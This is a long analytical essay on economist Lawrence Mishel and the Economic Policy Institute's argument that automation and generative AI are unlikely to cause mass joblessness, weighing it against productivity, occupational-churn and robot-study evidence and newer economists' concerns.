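# Lawrence Mishel's skepticism toward claims of AI-driven job loss

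## From robots to generative AI: who makes the argument and where it came from

Lawrence Mishel (born 1953) is an American labor economist who has spent most of his career at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that studies the economy, focusing on the interests of low- and middle-wage workers. He joined as research director in 1987, became president in 2002 and stepped down in 2017 to return to research. He is now a distinguished fellow. Since at least 1994, Mishel has argued that people blame technology for labor market problems that come mostly from policy. His EPI colleagues Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer have applied the argument to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images on request.

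EPI has close ties to organized labor. Eight unions pledged five years of funding when it opened in 1986, and by its own account unions supplied about 29 percent of its money between 2005 and 2009, against about 53 percent from foundations. Thea Lee, who succeeded Mishel as president, had been deputy chief of staff at the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, as EPI co-founder Robert Kuttner noted in his farewell to Mishel. EPI's lack of alarm about machines taking jobs is somewhat surprising for a union-backed institute, though the remedy that follows from its diagnosis is stronger unions, which its backers want in any case.

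### Displacement and mass joblessness

Mishel uses "automation" to mean the use of equipment or software to do work that people did before. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs to a technology, whatever happens to total employment. Mass joblessness is a large, lasting rise in unemployment, or fall in employment, across the whole economy. An economy can have a lot of displacement without mass joblessness if the people who lose jobs find others. Mishel and his colleagues accept that automation displaces workers, but deny that it has produced mass joblessness or is likely to.

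Their work also refers repeatedly to labor productivity and worker power. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Economists commonly read its growth as a sign of technological progress, since labor-saving machines raise output per hour. Worker power is workers' ability to win better pay and conditions, through unions, legal standards or plentiful alternative jobs. According to EPI, technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while who gets the proceeds depends on the balance of power between workers and employers.

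Displacement and mass joblessness are different claims, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made both in a May 2025 forecast. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, he warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and drive unemployment up to 10–20 percent. The second prediction does not follow from the first without an explanation of why displaced workers would fail to find other work. It is also far more extreme than it may sound. The Great Depression is the only time on record that American unemployment stayed above 10 percent for an extended period, and Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about half a percentage point while workers adjusted.

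### Who wrote what, from 1994 to 2026

The argument started with wages. American pay and productivity rose together in the decades after the Second World War, but from the late 1970s productivity kept climbing while typical pay stagnated. A 2017 Intercept profile of Mishel credits him and the economist Jared Bernstein with a well-known 1994 chart of that split. Many economists attributed the change to technology, and particularly to computers making educated workers more valuable. Mishel and Bernstein answered, also in 1994, that a steady influence cannot explain a change in trend, a point that has remained central to the EPI case. Automation continued both in the 1950s and 1960s, when median wages grew strongly, and after the late 1970s, when they stagnated. Anyone who blames automation for the stagnation has to show that it sped up or changed in character at about the right time.

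John Schmitt, Heidi Shierholz and Mishel used the same reasoning in *Don't Blame the Robots* (November 2013) to argue against "job polarization", the theory that computers drive inequality by shrinking middle-wage occupations while jobs grow at the top and bottom. The paper was again mainly about wages.

In May 2017, Mishel and Bivens turned mainly to joblessness in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, published by the Economic Policy Institute. They were responding to a study of industrial robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, and even more to the press coverage of it, which they thought had inflated modest and partly unreliable estimates into a "robot apocalypse". They granted that automation had displaced workers in particular occupations and industries, but saw no basis for saying that it had raised joblessness overall or would do so. Mishel returned to pay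 in 2022 with "How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression or wage inequality", an article in the journal *Industrial and Corporate Change*.

Mishel has a longer record on technology and wages than on technology and the number of jobs. The Stone Center's reading list for one of his talks, *Key articles for Mishel presentation*, has separate headings for the two subjects and lists only the 2017 report under "automation, robots and joblessness".

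The argument about generative AI comes from authors other than Mishel. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argued that AI, like most technologies before it, is unlikely to be a direct threat to American workers' jobs and pay. In announcing the report, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) said more bluntly that there is "little to fear from the direct effect of technological change". A second report followed later in 2024, with EPI's policy director Celine McNicholas among its authors. EPI's press release for it, *In the age of AI, new report explains how policymakers can empower workers*, calls mass joblessness from AI "highly unlikely", arguing that there is no compelling evidence that AI differs from earlier waves of technology.

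On May 7, 2026, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) held a webinar at which Bivens and Zipperer took questions from their colleague Samantha Sanders. According to EPI's notes, their alarm level was still "pretty low". They also asked people to specify which of three things they feared: a much higher unemployment rate, a burst of short-run movement between occupations, or displaced workers finding new jobs only at much lower pay. The third matters because it can happen even with unemployment at 4 percent, and the case against mass joblessness does not rule it out.

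The most recent writing on AI from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) is a series of policy briefs. Mary Beech wrote the first, *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, in October 2026. Margaret Poydock and Sanders wrote the second, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30 in partnership with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute. The briefs propose remedies EPI has long favored, but their tone is a little less sure. Beech wants a safety net that can "meet any scenario", which is more cautious than "highly unlikely".

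Mishel is not credited as an author on any of the AI texts. There is no known article, interview, post or talk since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in which he discusses ChatGPT, large language models or generative AI. He still has ties to the Economic Policy Institute, whose *Celebrating 40 years as the working people's think tank* lists him on the host committee for an anniversary event in October 2026, alongside the union leaders Liz Shuler, Shawn Fain and Randi Weingarten. It seems a fair guess, but only a guess, that he agrees with Bivens, who co-wrote both the 2017 robot report and the 2024 AI report.

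### The argument from repeated alarms

The 2024 Economic Policy Institute report begins with earlier fears about technology and jobs. Bivens and Zipperer briefly mention the Luddites, the British textile workers who fought new machinery in the early nineteenth century, and then list more recent scares: in the early 1980s, personal computers and "technological unemployment"; in the early 2000s, the offshoring of white-collar work that information technology had made possible; in the 2010s, robots and self-driving vehicles; and now AI. None of the earlier technologies produced the lasting mass joblessness that people feared.

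Bivens and Zipperer note that the list omits the mid- to late 1990s, when the internet and online commerce arrived. They consider this the technological change with by far the largest economic effect in several decades, and productivity growth did jump. Yet they could find no serious wave of concern about technology and jobs from those years, which most people remember as prosperous. They explain that unemployment fell low enough to draw in people whom employers had long passed over and to give most workers real raises. They conclude that poor policy choices, rather than technology, held the labor market back. They call technology an "alibi" that draws attention away from the policies that weakened workers' bargaining position.

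The claim about the 1990s is slightly oversimplified. Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work*, a widely read book published in 1995, forecast that computers would leave masses of people without jobs. But one book doesn't amount to a wave of such forecasts, and Rifkin's also failed, so it arguably strengthens the list of failed forecasts. A bigger problem is that the late 1990s also had a huge investment boom. Building a new technology creates spending and jobs right away, while any displacement comes later. Bivens and Zipperer themselves said in the 2026 webinar that AI-related spending, on data centers and through a rising stock market, accounted for about half of American growth in 2025. A good labor market while a technology is being built is therefore weak evidence about what happens once firms use it.

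Bivens and Zipperer also note that much of the concern about automation in recent decades coincided with bad outcomes for most workers. The present alarm fits that pattern less well, at least on unemployment. The scares of the early 1980s, early 2000s and early 2010s all came during or soon after recessions, when people had reason to worry about work and looked for something to blame. Worry about AI took off while American unemployment was below 5 percent, so a slump does not explain it.

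Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb from probability theory, gives a rough idea of how much a run of false alarms should count for. If something has happened *s* times in *n* comparable trials, and nothing else is known, the rule puts the chance of its happening next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four false alarms, counting the Luddites, give 1/6, or about 17 percent. Transformer lists seven technologies that people once expected to cause mass unemployment, from the printing press to the cash machine, which would lower the figure to 1/9, or about 11 percent. Getting below 1 percent would take about a hundred false alarms. These numbers are not estimates of the risk from AI, since the rule ignores everything known about the technology and the economy, but they do show that a short record cannot make a bad outcome negligible. The rule also assumes that the new case is the same sort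 of thing as the old ones, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether this time is different

In their 2017 Economic Policy Institute report, Mishel and Bivens wrote that people who predict mass joblessness "have failed to articulate why 'this time will be different.'" They acknowledged that very rapid automation could eliminate jobs faster than new ones are created, but set that possibility aside as speculation. Their criticism of the robot literature was fair, because industrial robots weld or lift, and a displaced welder can look for work that robots don't do.

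Some economists have since offered an answer that is more specific than the alarm about robots was. Earlier technologies took over a limited set of tasks and then more or less stopped, which left people time to move into the remaining ones. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, told Transformer that AI has kept improving across a wide range of mental work "and we don't know where the ceiling is". Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia argued that if machines can learn newly created jobs faster and more cheaply than people can, displaced workers have "nothing to switch to". This challenges the historical argument, which depends on displaced workers moving into other jobs. But it holds only if AI becomes good at nearly everything, including physical work, and firms adopt it faster than workers can move.

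In April 2026 the New York Times described a change of mood among economists, in an article the Oman Observer ran as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Most economists still saw little sign of AI in the job market, but their view of what might be coming had changed. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago dated his shift to late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could work through a problem step by step. Others had changed their view only in the previous few months, with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution tried the new tools and found that she no longer needed anyone to do the basic research she used to give to students and recent graduates, and had once done herself.

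Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, went further that autumn. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did in his day. He had earlier told a reporter that, given a choice between 20 staff members and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many friends and former colleagues disliked the remark. Furman claims only that he is "not so obviously wrong", and he worries that unrealistic denials of the risk will hinder preparation for it.

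These conversions deserve some weight. Kinder, Imas and Furman know the history of false alarms as well as anyone at EPI, and they changed their minds because of what they saw the systems do. But Kinder and Furman saw displacement, or the potential for it, in one kind of office, which doesn't directly show whether a research assistant who is not hired in Washington finds work somewhere else. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, made a related objection in the Times article, that the debate dwells too much on what the technology can do. Hospitals, for example, kept paper records for decades after they could have stopped. Imas emphasized the speed of change. If it is slow, employment has time to adjust, but if it is fast, "you can get really wacky things start happening". Mishel and Bivens had set aside a similar possibility as speculation nine years earlier.

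In a 2024 Economic Policy Institute (EPI) report, Bivens and Zipperer asked whether they might be wrong about AI and answered, "It's possible," but added that there was no evidence of it yet. At the 2026 webinar, Sanders asked what would follow if AI did bring unprecedented job loss. The answer in EPI's notes is that the owners of AI would gain while everyone else lost, and that ownership would then have to be redistributed. This differs from EPI's usual remedy of more bargaining power for workers, because workers whom no employer needs have little to bargain with.

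For now the two economists treat AI as one more technological shock "until proven otherwise". That is a defensible starting point, but much depends on what would count as proof and how early it would arrive. In 2017, Mishel and Bivens argued that if automation were surging, the evidence should appear in statistics on productivity, investment and the movement of workers between occupations.

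## Productivity and job-change statistics as the test of an automation surge

When a firm replaces workers with machines, it buys equipment or software and then produces the same output with fewer hours of work. If firms across the economy do this at a rising rate, investment in equipment and software should grow faster, as should output per hour, and employment should shift faster out of the occupations that machines take over. In their 2017 Economic Policy Institute report, Mishel and Bivens found that all three had slowed. They concluded that there had been no surge of automation, so a surge could not explain the job market's problems.

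Mishel and Bivens were answering the claim that automation was accelerating, perhaps "exponentially". Their test, which uses productivity and job-change statistics, does little to counter the view that automation proceeds at a steady pace and does steady harm. They answered that view separately, arguing that unemployment had not kept rising decade after decade.

### Growth accounting

Economists split the growth of labor productivity into three parts, using an identity from what they call growth accounting:

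*growth in labor productivity = growth in total factor productivity + capital deepening + improvement in labor quality*

Capital deepening is the contribution to productivity growth of more and better equipment per hour worked. It equals the growth of capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of income. If capital earns about a third of income and capital per hour grows by 3 percent, capital deepening adds about 1 percentage point. Labor quality improves mainly because the workforce becomes more educated. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that measured labor and capital do not explain, and many economists treat it as the purest measure of technological progress.

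In their 2024 Economic Policy Institute report, Bivens and Zipperer preferred labor productivity to total factor productivity. They give the examples of checkout scanners and the word processors that replaced typewriters. Most people would call both technological progress, but growth accounting treats them as better tools, or capital deepening, which doesn't raise total factor productivity. Labor productivity is also easier to measure and interpret, while total factor productivity is a residual that economists have nicknamed a "measure of our ignorance". Labor productivity seems like the right choice for a question about machines replacing labor, because a machine that does a worker's job at about the same cost raises output per hour but not total factor productivity.

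### The slowdown up to 2016

Mishel and Bivens calculated average annual growth rates from data that John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had compiled:

| Period | Labor productivity | Capital | IT hardware | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1973 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 10.6% | n/a |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 12.9% | 16.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 15.6% | 16.3% |
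| 2002–2007 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| 2007–2016 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

After 2007 every series grew more slowly than in any earlier period in the table. Growth in software investment fell to 4.2 percent a year, after nearly three decades at about 16 percent. The slowdown in equipment investment and the small gains in output per hour are hard to reconcile with a rapid spread of robots and software through workplaces in the 2010s.

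The fall in software growth is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Firms had little software in 1973, which made 16 percent growth much easier to reach. They had a great deal by 2007, so 4 percent growth in the later period could still mean a lot of new software. The productivity figures don't have this problem.

The table's figures for 1973 to 1995 also complicate the test, because investment in hardware and software grew very fast while labor productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year. The economist Robert Solow was referring to this puzzle in 1987 when he joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Someone applying the test in 1990 would have gotten opposite answers from the investment and productivity figures.

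### Occupational churn

The other indicator is occupational churn, the share of employment that moves between occupations over a period. Mishel and Bivens calculated how much each of 250 occupations' share of total employment changed over a decade. They added up the absolute values of these changes and halved the total, because any share one occupation loses is gained by others and would otherwise be counted twice.

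Suppose an economy has only cashiers, nurses and drivers. Over ten years, cashiers go from 50 to 44 percent of employment, nurses from 30 to 34 percent and drivers from 20 to 22 percent. The changes of 6, 4 and 2 points add up to 12, and churn is half that, or 6 percent. This can happen without any cashier becoming a nurse, because cashiers can retire while young people train as nurses.

By this measure, American churn was 13.4 percent in the 1940s and stayed between about 12 and 13 percent through the 1970s. It was a little over 9 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, 6.3 percent in the 2000s, and 6.1 percent in 2010–2015 (the five-year figure doubled for comparison with full decades). Some of the early churn came from people leaving farming, which fell from 14.3 percent of employment in 1940 to 2.5 percent in 1960. Excluding farm occupations, churn after 2000 was still 45 percent lower than in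 1940–1980. The 2024 Economic Policy Institute report reprints the chart as part of its case about AI.

Low churn is good evidence against the idea that technology was eliminating whole occupations at an unusual rate, but weaker evidence about joblessness. If every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs, each one's share of employment would stay the same and churn would be zero. Trade and changes in what consumers buy also affect churn, as Mishel and Bivens acknowledged, so a rise would not by itself show that automation was responsible.

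### Extending the test to AI

Bivens and Zipperer extended the argument in a 2024 Economic Policy Institute report. Productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. They put the most optimistic forecasts of AI's contribution at about 1 percentage point a year, which would raise growth to 2.5 percent. U.S. productivity grew at least that fast for decades after the Second World War, and average unemployment was lower than in recent decades.

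The report's notes cite a higher forecast, a boost of 1.5 points estimated by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs. Bivens and Zipperer marked it down because firms might adopt AI slowly or use it in place of other new technology. Even the full 1.5 points would bring growth to only 3 percent, below the 1947–1973 average. Such forecasts depend heavily on their inputs. Daron Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity but reached a very different conclusion, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

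The postwar comparison shows that fast productivity growth can coincide with low unemployment, but not that massive job loss would require even faster growth. If unemployment rose from 4 to 10 percent over five years, the low end of Dario Amodei's forecast, while output grew just as it would have otherwise, total hours would end up about 6 percent lower and output per hour nearly 7 percent higher. That would add roughly 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, bringing it to 2.8 percent, which is still slower than in the postwar decades. At the high end of the forecast, 20 percent unemployment, productivity would have to grow by more than 5 percent a year, far above anything in the table. The productivity statistics would therefore clearly show the worst outcome, but productivity growth with 10 percent unemployment could look the same as in a good decade. Telling those two apart takes figures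 on employment and on whether spending is keeping up with what the economy can produce.

Jason Furman is much more worried about jobs than EPI is, yet his productivity forecast is almost identical to the optimistic case in the 2024 report. In July 2026 he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*).

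### When gains arrive late or stay small

New technologies often take decades to raise productivity. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) gives the example of electricity. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting twenty years later, and by the early 1920s factories had electrified only half of their capacity. Steam-powered factories crowded their machines around a central driveshaft. Electric motors let owners spread machines out along a production line, but only after they had redesigned the building. Productivity is sluggish at first, while firms pay for the reorganization, and rises later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. On this view, the statistics should show little change in the early years of AI, whatever happens later.

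EPI has a good reply about present harm. A firm that has not yet worked out how to produce more with fewer people has not yet replaced those people. Furman's account of American companies in the Yicai interview fits this. He says some have hired staff to figure out how to use AI but have not increased output, so their productivity has fallen. Most barely use AI, and perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and gained a lot. The early part of a J-curve may therefore add jobs. But the reply holds only while the delay lasts, and the possibility of a delay makes a quiet decade much less reassuring about the next one, since the computer spending of 1973–1995 came before the productivity boom of 1995–2002.

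Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo raised a different problem, which Deming and colleagues summarize. When automation greatly raises productivity, it makes goods cheaper and people richer, and their extra spending creates work elsewhere. "So-so" technologies replace workers without saving much money, so new work elsewhere doesn't make up for the lost jobs. Self-checkout in shops is their example. If AI turned out to be mostly like this, with customer-service bots that cost nearly as much as the staff they replace and are no better, workers could lose out while productivity barely changed.

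This objection is serious for a test based on total factor productivity, but weaker for one based on output per hour. Suppose so-so machines took over 1 percent of all hours worked in the economy, and the people who had worked those hours stayed idle. If total output did not change, output per hour would rise by about 1 percent, however poor the machines were. Retail offers some evidence that displacement shows up in labor productivity. Between 2013 and 2023 the United States lost 850,000 retail sales jobs, which Deming and colleagues attribute largely to online shopping, and labor productivity growth in retail reached 4 to 5 percent a year, compared with an average of about 2 percent across all sectors.

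So-so automation could still fail to show up in the productivity statistics in two ways. Displaced workers might move into less productive jobs, which would pull the average back down. They would be harmed by lower pay rather than mass joblessness. Or they might cut their spending so much that output fell along with hours. Productivity would then hardly change while unemployment rose, and the episode would look like an ordinary recession.

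### Looking backward, and the rise in churn since 2010

All of these statistics describe the past, but Mishel and Bivens used figures ending in 2016 to say there was no sign of an automation surge that could be expected to accelerate soon. The inference had some basis, since firms have to invest before they can automate, and investment was weak. People who predicted a robot apocalypse also tended to say that it had already begun, which the data could contradict. Mishel and Bivens's forecast has a mixed record. As they expected, mass joblessness did not follow, but the slowdown in productivity did not last.

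AI may also give less warning than robots did. Companies have to buy and install robots, which takes time and shows up as their own investment, but they can subscribe to an AI system within a week, using data centers others have already built.

The evidence on occupations has changed too. Deming and colleagues, using about 20 broad occupational groups and records going back to 1880, agree with EPI about the long slowdown and found 1990–2017 to be the most stable period in their series. But when they extended the last period to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and in a separate survey running to 2024 it was slightly higher again. They point to several changes behind this, including growth in science, technology and engineering jobs from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, and a decline in retail sales jobs from 7.5 to 5.7 percent between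 2013 and 2023.

Some of the increase is just arithmetic. The new periods are 12 and 14 years long, which leaves time for more change than the ten-year periods next to them. The pandemic also fell in the middle. And the data stop in April 2024, when, as Deming and colleagues say themselves, it was probably too early to see any direct effect of ChatGPT. They leave open whether the faster change was a temporary result of COVID-19 or an early sign of disruption from AI. (Their figures are not comparable in level with EPI's, because they do not halve the sum and because broad groups hide movement within each group.)

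Bivens and Zipperer had partly anticipated this. In a note to the 2024 Economic Policy Institute report, they said that some measures of churn, such as moves between jobs, seemed to have been rising since about 2015 and had jumped during the pandemic, but that even a pronounced rise would probably not approach the historical peaks. That still looks right, since Deming and colleagues also find that 1940–1970 was the most volatile period. In the main text, however, they say that technology has not led to faster churn "even in recent years", a claim that needs newer data because the report's chart ends in 2015.

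### What the latest figures show

American productivity growth has picked up. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Average productivity was 2.1 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Quarterly figures vary widely, so the average over the business cycle is more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, with output growing by 2.7 percent and hours by 0.4 percent.

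The 2024 EPI report put productivity growth over the same business cycle at just under 1.5 percent a year, which was part of why Bivens and Zipperer called recent growth "historically slow". Later data and revisions have made that description out of date, but Quartz (2026) noted in June that the average since 2019, then 2.1 percent, only matched the long-run rate since 1947. By the 2024 report's reasoning, growth of this kind is welcome and does not threaten jobs, and a return to the average is weak evidence of an automation surge.

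There are also good reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the productivity acceleration. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates its beginning to the start of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out and before many firms could have reorganized around it. Indeed Hiring Lab treats the rise as the reversal of a slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022, when employers added people faster than output. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics adds that slow labor force growth is holding down hours while output keeps rising. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, conclude that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread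 of generative AI. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, accepts this but expects the gains to come.

Furman puts AI's total contribution since 2019 at about half a percentage point. Output per hour is now nearly 5 percent higher than if the 1.5 percent trend had continued, so on his estimate AI accounts for roughly a tenth of the improvement. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD is more skeptical. He told Yicai that none of the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity, which had since been falling. EPI's measure counts the extra equipment per worker as technology, so it shows a real pickup where Mihov's shows no technological improvement.

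Of the indicators in Mishel and Bivens's 2017 report, investment has changed most clearly from what they found. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centers, including the chips inside them, has risen sharply enough to push up the price of memory chips. Mishel and Bivens treated weak investment in computers and software as a sign that no automation surge was coming, so by their reasoning this rise should count as a warning. But they had in mind firms buying machines to replace their own workers. A few technology companies are building data centers because they expect other firms to want AI, and they could be wrong about how much.

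The statistics therefore still favor the skeptics on what AI has done so far, though less decisively than in 2017. They no longer support the broader claim that nothing is speeding up. The third-quarter figures also put labor's share of output at 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. More automation and greater employer power over pay would both be expected to lower that share, so the figure does little to settle the dispute between EPI and its critics.

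The productivity test is also too imprecise to give an early warning. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing its estimates of output. Together with one new quarter of data, that raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Furman's half a point, spread over the same period, is less than 0.1 points a year. AI's effect could grow to several times its present size and still be hard to detect for a year or more.

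## Why lost jobs need not add up to mass unemployment

In *Robots and Jobs* (2017), which Mishel and Bivens criticized the same year, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. By that estimate, robots eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs nationwide from 1990 to 2007.

### The robot study

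In their Economic Policy Institute report, Mishel and Bivens first answered that these numbers were small. Even 670,000 lost jobs over 17 years is only about 40,000 a year, or about 2 percent of the jobs the country was adding each year at the time.

Mishel and Bivens also compared robots with imports from China. Acemoglu and Restrepo had noted that robots eliminated about a third as many jobs as Chinese imports did over the whole period, but those imports grew much faster after 1999. Mishel and Bivens therefore used the growth of imports to divide the trade effect between the periods before and after 1999. If robots eliminated *R* jobs over the 17 years, Chinese imports eliminated about *R* from 1990 to 1999 and 2*R* from 1999 to 2007. Over those last eight years, imports eliminated about *R*/4 jobs a year, a little over four times the robots' average of *R*/17.

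The comparison with trade fairly answers newspapers that called automation the bigger threat. It is less reassuring about robots themselves, since Chinese imports severely damaged many manufacturing towns. Job losses from robots were also small partly because American industry added only about one robot per thousand workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that losses would grow if robots spread.

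Mishel and Bivens's more basic objection to the national total was that a local gap in jobs doesn't translate directly into a national loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Zones whose industries adopted many robots lost jobs relative to zones whose industries adopted few, and Mishel and Bivens thought these local estimates were high quality. Suppose, though, that robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, and a family in Arizona spends the savings on restaurant meals, which creates work in Arizona. A comparison of the two states would show Michigan falling further behind, even though the country had gained a job.

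Acemoglu and Restrepo knew this, so they used a model of trade between zones to get from the local estimates to a national one. Mishel and Bivens rejected two of its assumptions. The model assumed full employment in both 1990 and 2007, so a shortage of spending could not affect jobs. It also assumed that supply and demand alone set wages, with no role for unions or other institutions. Mishel and Bivens acknowledged that dropping these assumptions could increase the estimated harm from robots. If robots shift income to wealthy owners, who save more of it, total spending may fall.

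The final version of the study, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), puts the local loss at 0.39 points and the national loss at 0.2 points per robot per thousand workers. The national figure is lower because the model counts cheaper goods and shared profits in other places, which offset about half of the local loss. MIT Sloan translates the result into about 400,000 jobs, near the bottom of the original range. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not appear to have replied to Mishel and Bivens directly, though according to SciTechDaily, Acemoglu said the study does not support predictions that robots will take every job.

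Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no job losses from other investment in information technology, but the two sides interpret this result differently. Mishel and Bivens count that investment as automation, and since it is probably much larger than investment in robots, they conclude that automation as a whole has been good for employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that robots are different because they take over tasks that people did, whereas most equipment does not. If AI mostly works like a spreadsheet, Mishel and Bivens's interpretation is more relevant. If it takes over office tasks the way welding robots took over welding, the robot estimates are a better guide, and AI could affect far more jobs than robots have.

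### How other industries absorb the loss

Spending elsewhere, as in the Arizona example, is only one offset to lost jobs. Customers may also buy more of the cheaper product itself, which saves some jobs in the industry that automated. Firms that use the product as an input benefit too, and workers are needed to build, install and maintain the machines. Mishel and Bivens give the example of farming, which employed around half of American workers in 1880 and a fifth in 1940. Food became cheaper, and households spent the difference on the output of other industries.

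In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) tried to measure these effects in 28 industries across 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They traced how productivity growth in one industry affected employment there, in the industries it traded with, and in the wider economy as incomes rose. They measured an industry's technological progress by productivity growth in the same industry in other countries, to keep its own booms and slumps from distorting the results.

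Bivens and Zipperer summarize the results in their 2024 Economic Policy Institute report. When productivity in a sector such as manufacturing rises by 1 percent, employment there falls by about 0.1 percent. Spending from the extra income adds back almost 0.1 percent, and cheaper inputs for other industries add almost 0.2 percent. Taken at face value, these figures imply a net gain of a little under 0.2 percent. Bivens and Zipperer caution in a note that these are "very rough estimates" taken from a chart.

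This is good evidence that the offsets were large enough in the past. But Autor and Salomons measured progress by total factor productivity, which combines automation with every other kind of improvement, so their average could hide a minority of innovations that harm workers. They say their method cannot show whether AI or robots are harder on workers than earlier technologies were.

Autor and Salomons's other main finding is that automation lowered labor's share of income in the industries where it happened, and that gains elsewhere did not make up for it. They report that the effect was absent in the 1970s and has grown since, mostly because wages have responded less to productivity. Bivens and Zipperer leave out the finding about labor's share when they discuss the study, although it fits their view that workers' main problem is getting a share of the gains.

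### The demand argument

For EPI, even a failure of these offsets would not have to mean mass joblessness, because governments can raise total spending. The argument rests on an identity:

*growth in hours worked ≈ growth in output − growth in labor productivity*

Suppose output grows by 2 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, so hours worked grow by 0.5 percent. If AI raises productivity growth to 2.5 percent and output growth stays at 2 percent, hours shrink by 0.5 percent a year, and after a decade there is nearly 10 percent less work than there would have been. If output growth rises to 3 percent, hours still grow by 0.5 percent. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, notes from a briefing in early 2026, Bivens therefore calls faster productivity growth a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for a wave of job loss.

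Faster productivity growth lets the economy produce more, but someone has to buy the extra output. Unemployment rises when total spending by households, businesses and governments (aggregate demand) falls short of what the economy could produce if nearly all willing workers had jobs (potential output). Bivens and Zipperer compare this shortfall to a hotel with rooms and staff for 50 parties that gets only 45. The Federal Reserve can raise demand by cutting interest rates, and Congress can do so by spending more or taxing less. In December 2020, unemployment was 6.7 percent and the country was losing jobs again. Congress passed two large relief packages over the next few months, and by the end of 2021 unemployment was below 4 percent.

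To find out which side of the economy causes unemployment, Bivens and Zipperer compared growth in the year before each recession with growth during it:

| Start of recession | Change in actual growth (points) | Change in potential growth (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | −5.7 | −0.9 |
| 1981 | −6.3 | +0.5 |
| 1990 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2001 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| 2007 | −4.7 | −0.2 |
| Average | −4.5 | −0.4 |

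If a burst of technological progress had made workers unnecessary, potential output should have sped up. It slowed slightly on average, while actual output plunged. (Bivens and Zipperer write that potential growth slowed every time, but their own figures show a small increase in 1981.)

The table is strong evidence that weak demand caused these recessions, but it is a poor test of technological unemployment, which would probably build up over years as demand failed to keep pace. Potential output is also an estimate that moves slowly, so it probably wouldn't show a sudden jump even if one had occurred. The report's averages over whole business cycles are a better test. Productivity grew by 4.1 percent a year in the cycle that began in 1948, when unemployment averaged 4.2 percent, and by only 1.2 percent in the cycle that began in 1973, when unemployment averaged 6.7 percent. Across all twelve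 cycles since the war, faster productivity growth went with lower unemployment. Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge in a note that some of the causation may run the other way, since firms invest more in saving labor when business is good and workers are scarce.

A bigger weakness is that governments can supply the missing demand, but nothing guarantees that they will. The economist Hans Neisser argued in 1942 that theory alone cannot predict whether new investment will outpace displacement. A year later, Michał Kalecki argued that business leaders would resist permanent full employment because the threat of dismissal helps them control workers. EPI's own account of the American economy supports this pessimism. Bivens and Zipperer write that unemployment was too high for much of the past four decades, and Bivens blames the weak job market of the 2010s on governments that cut spending too soon.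 It is odd to rely on policymakers to prevent mass joblessness from AI while holding that they tolerated needless unemployment for so long.

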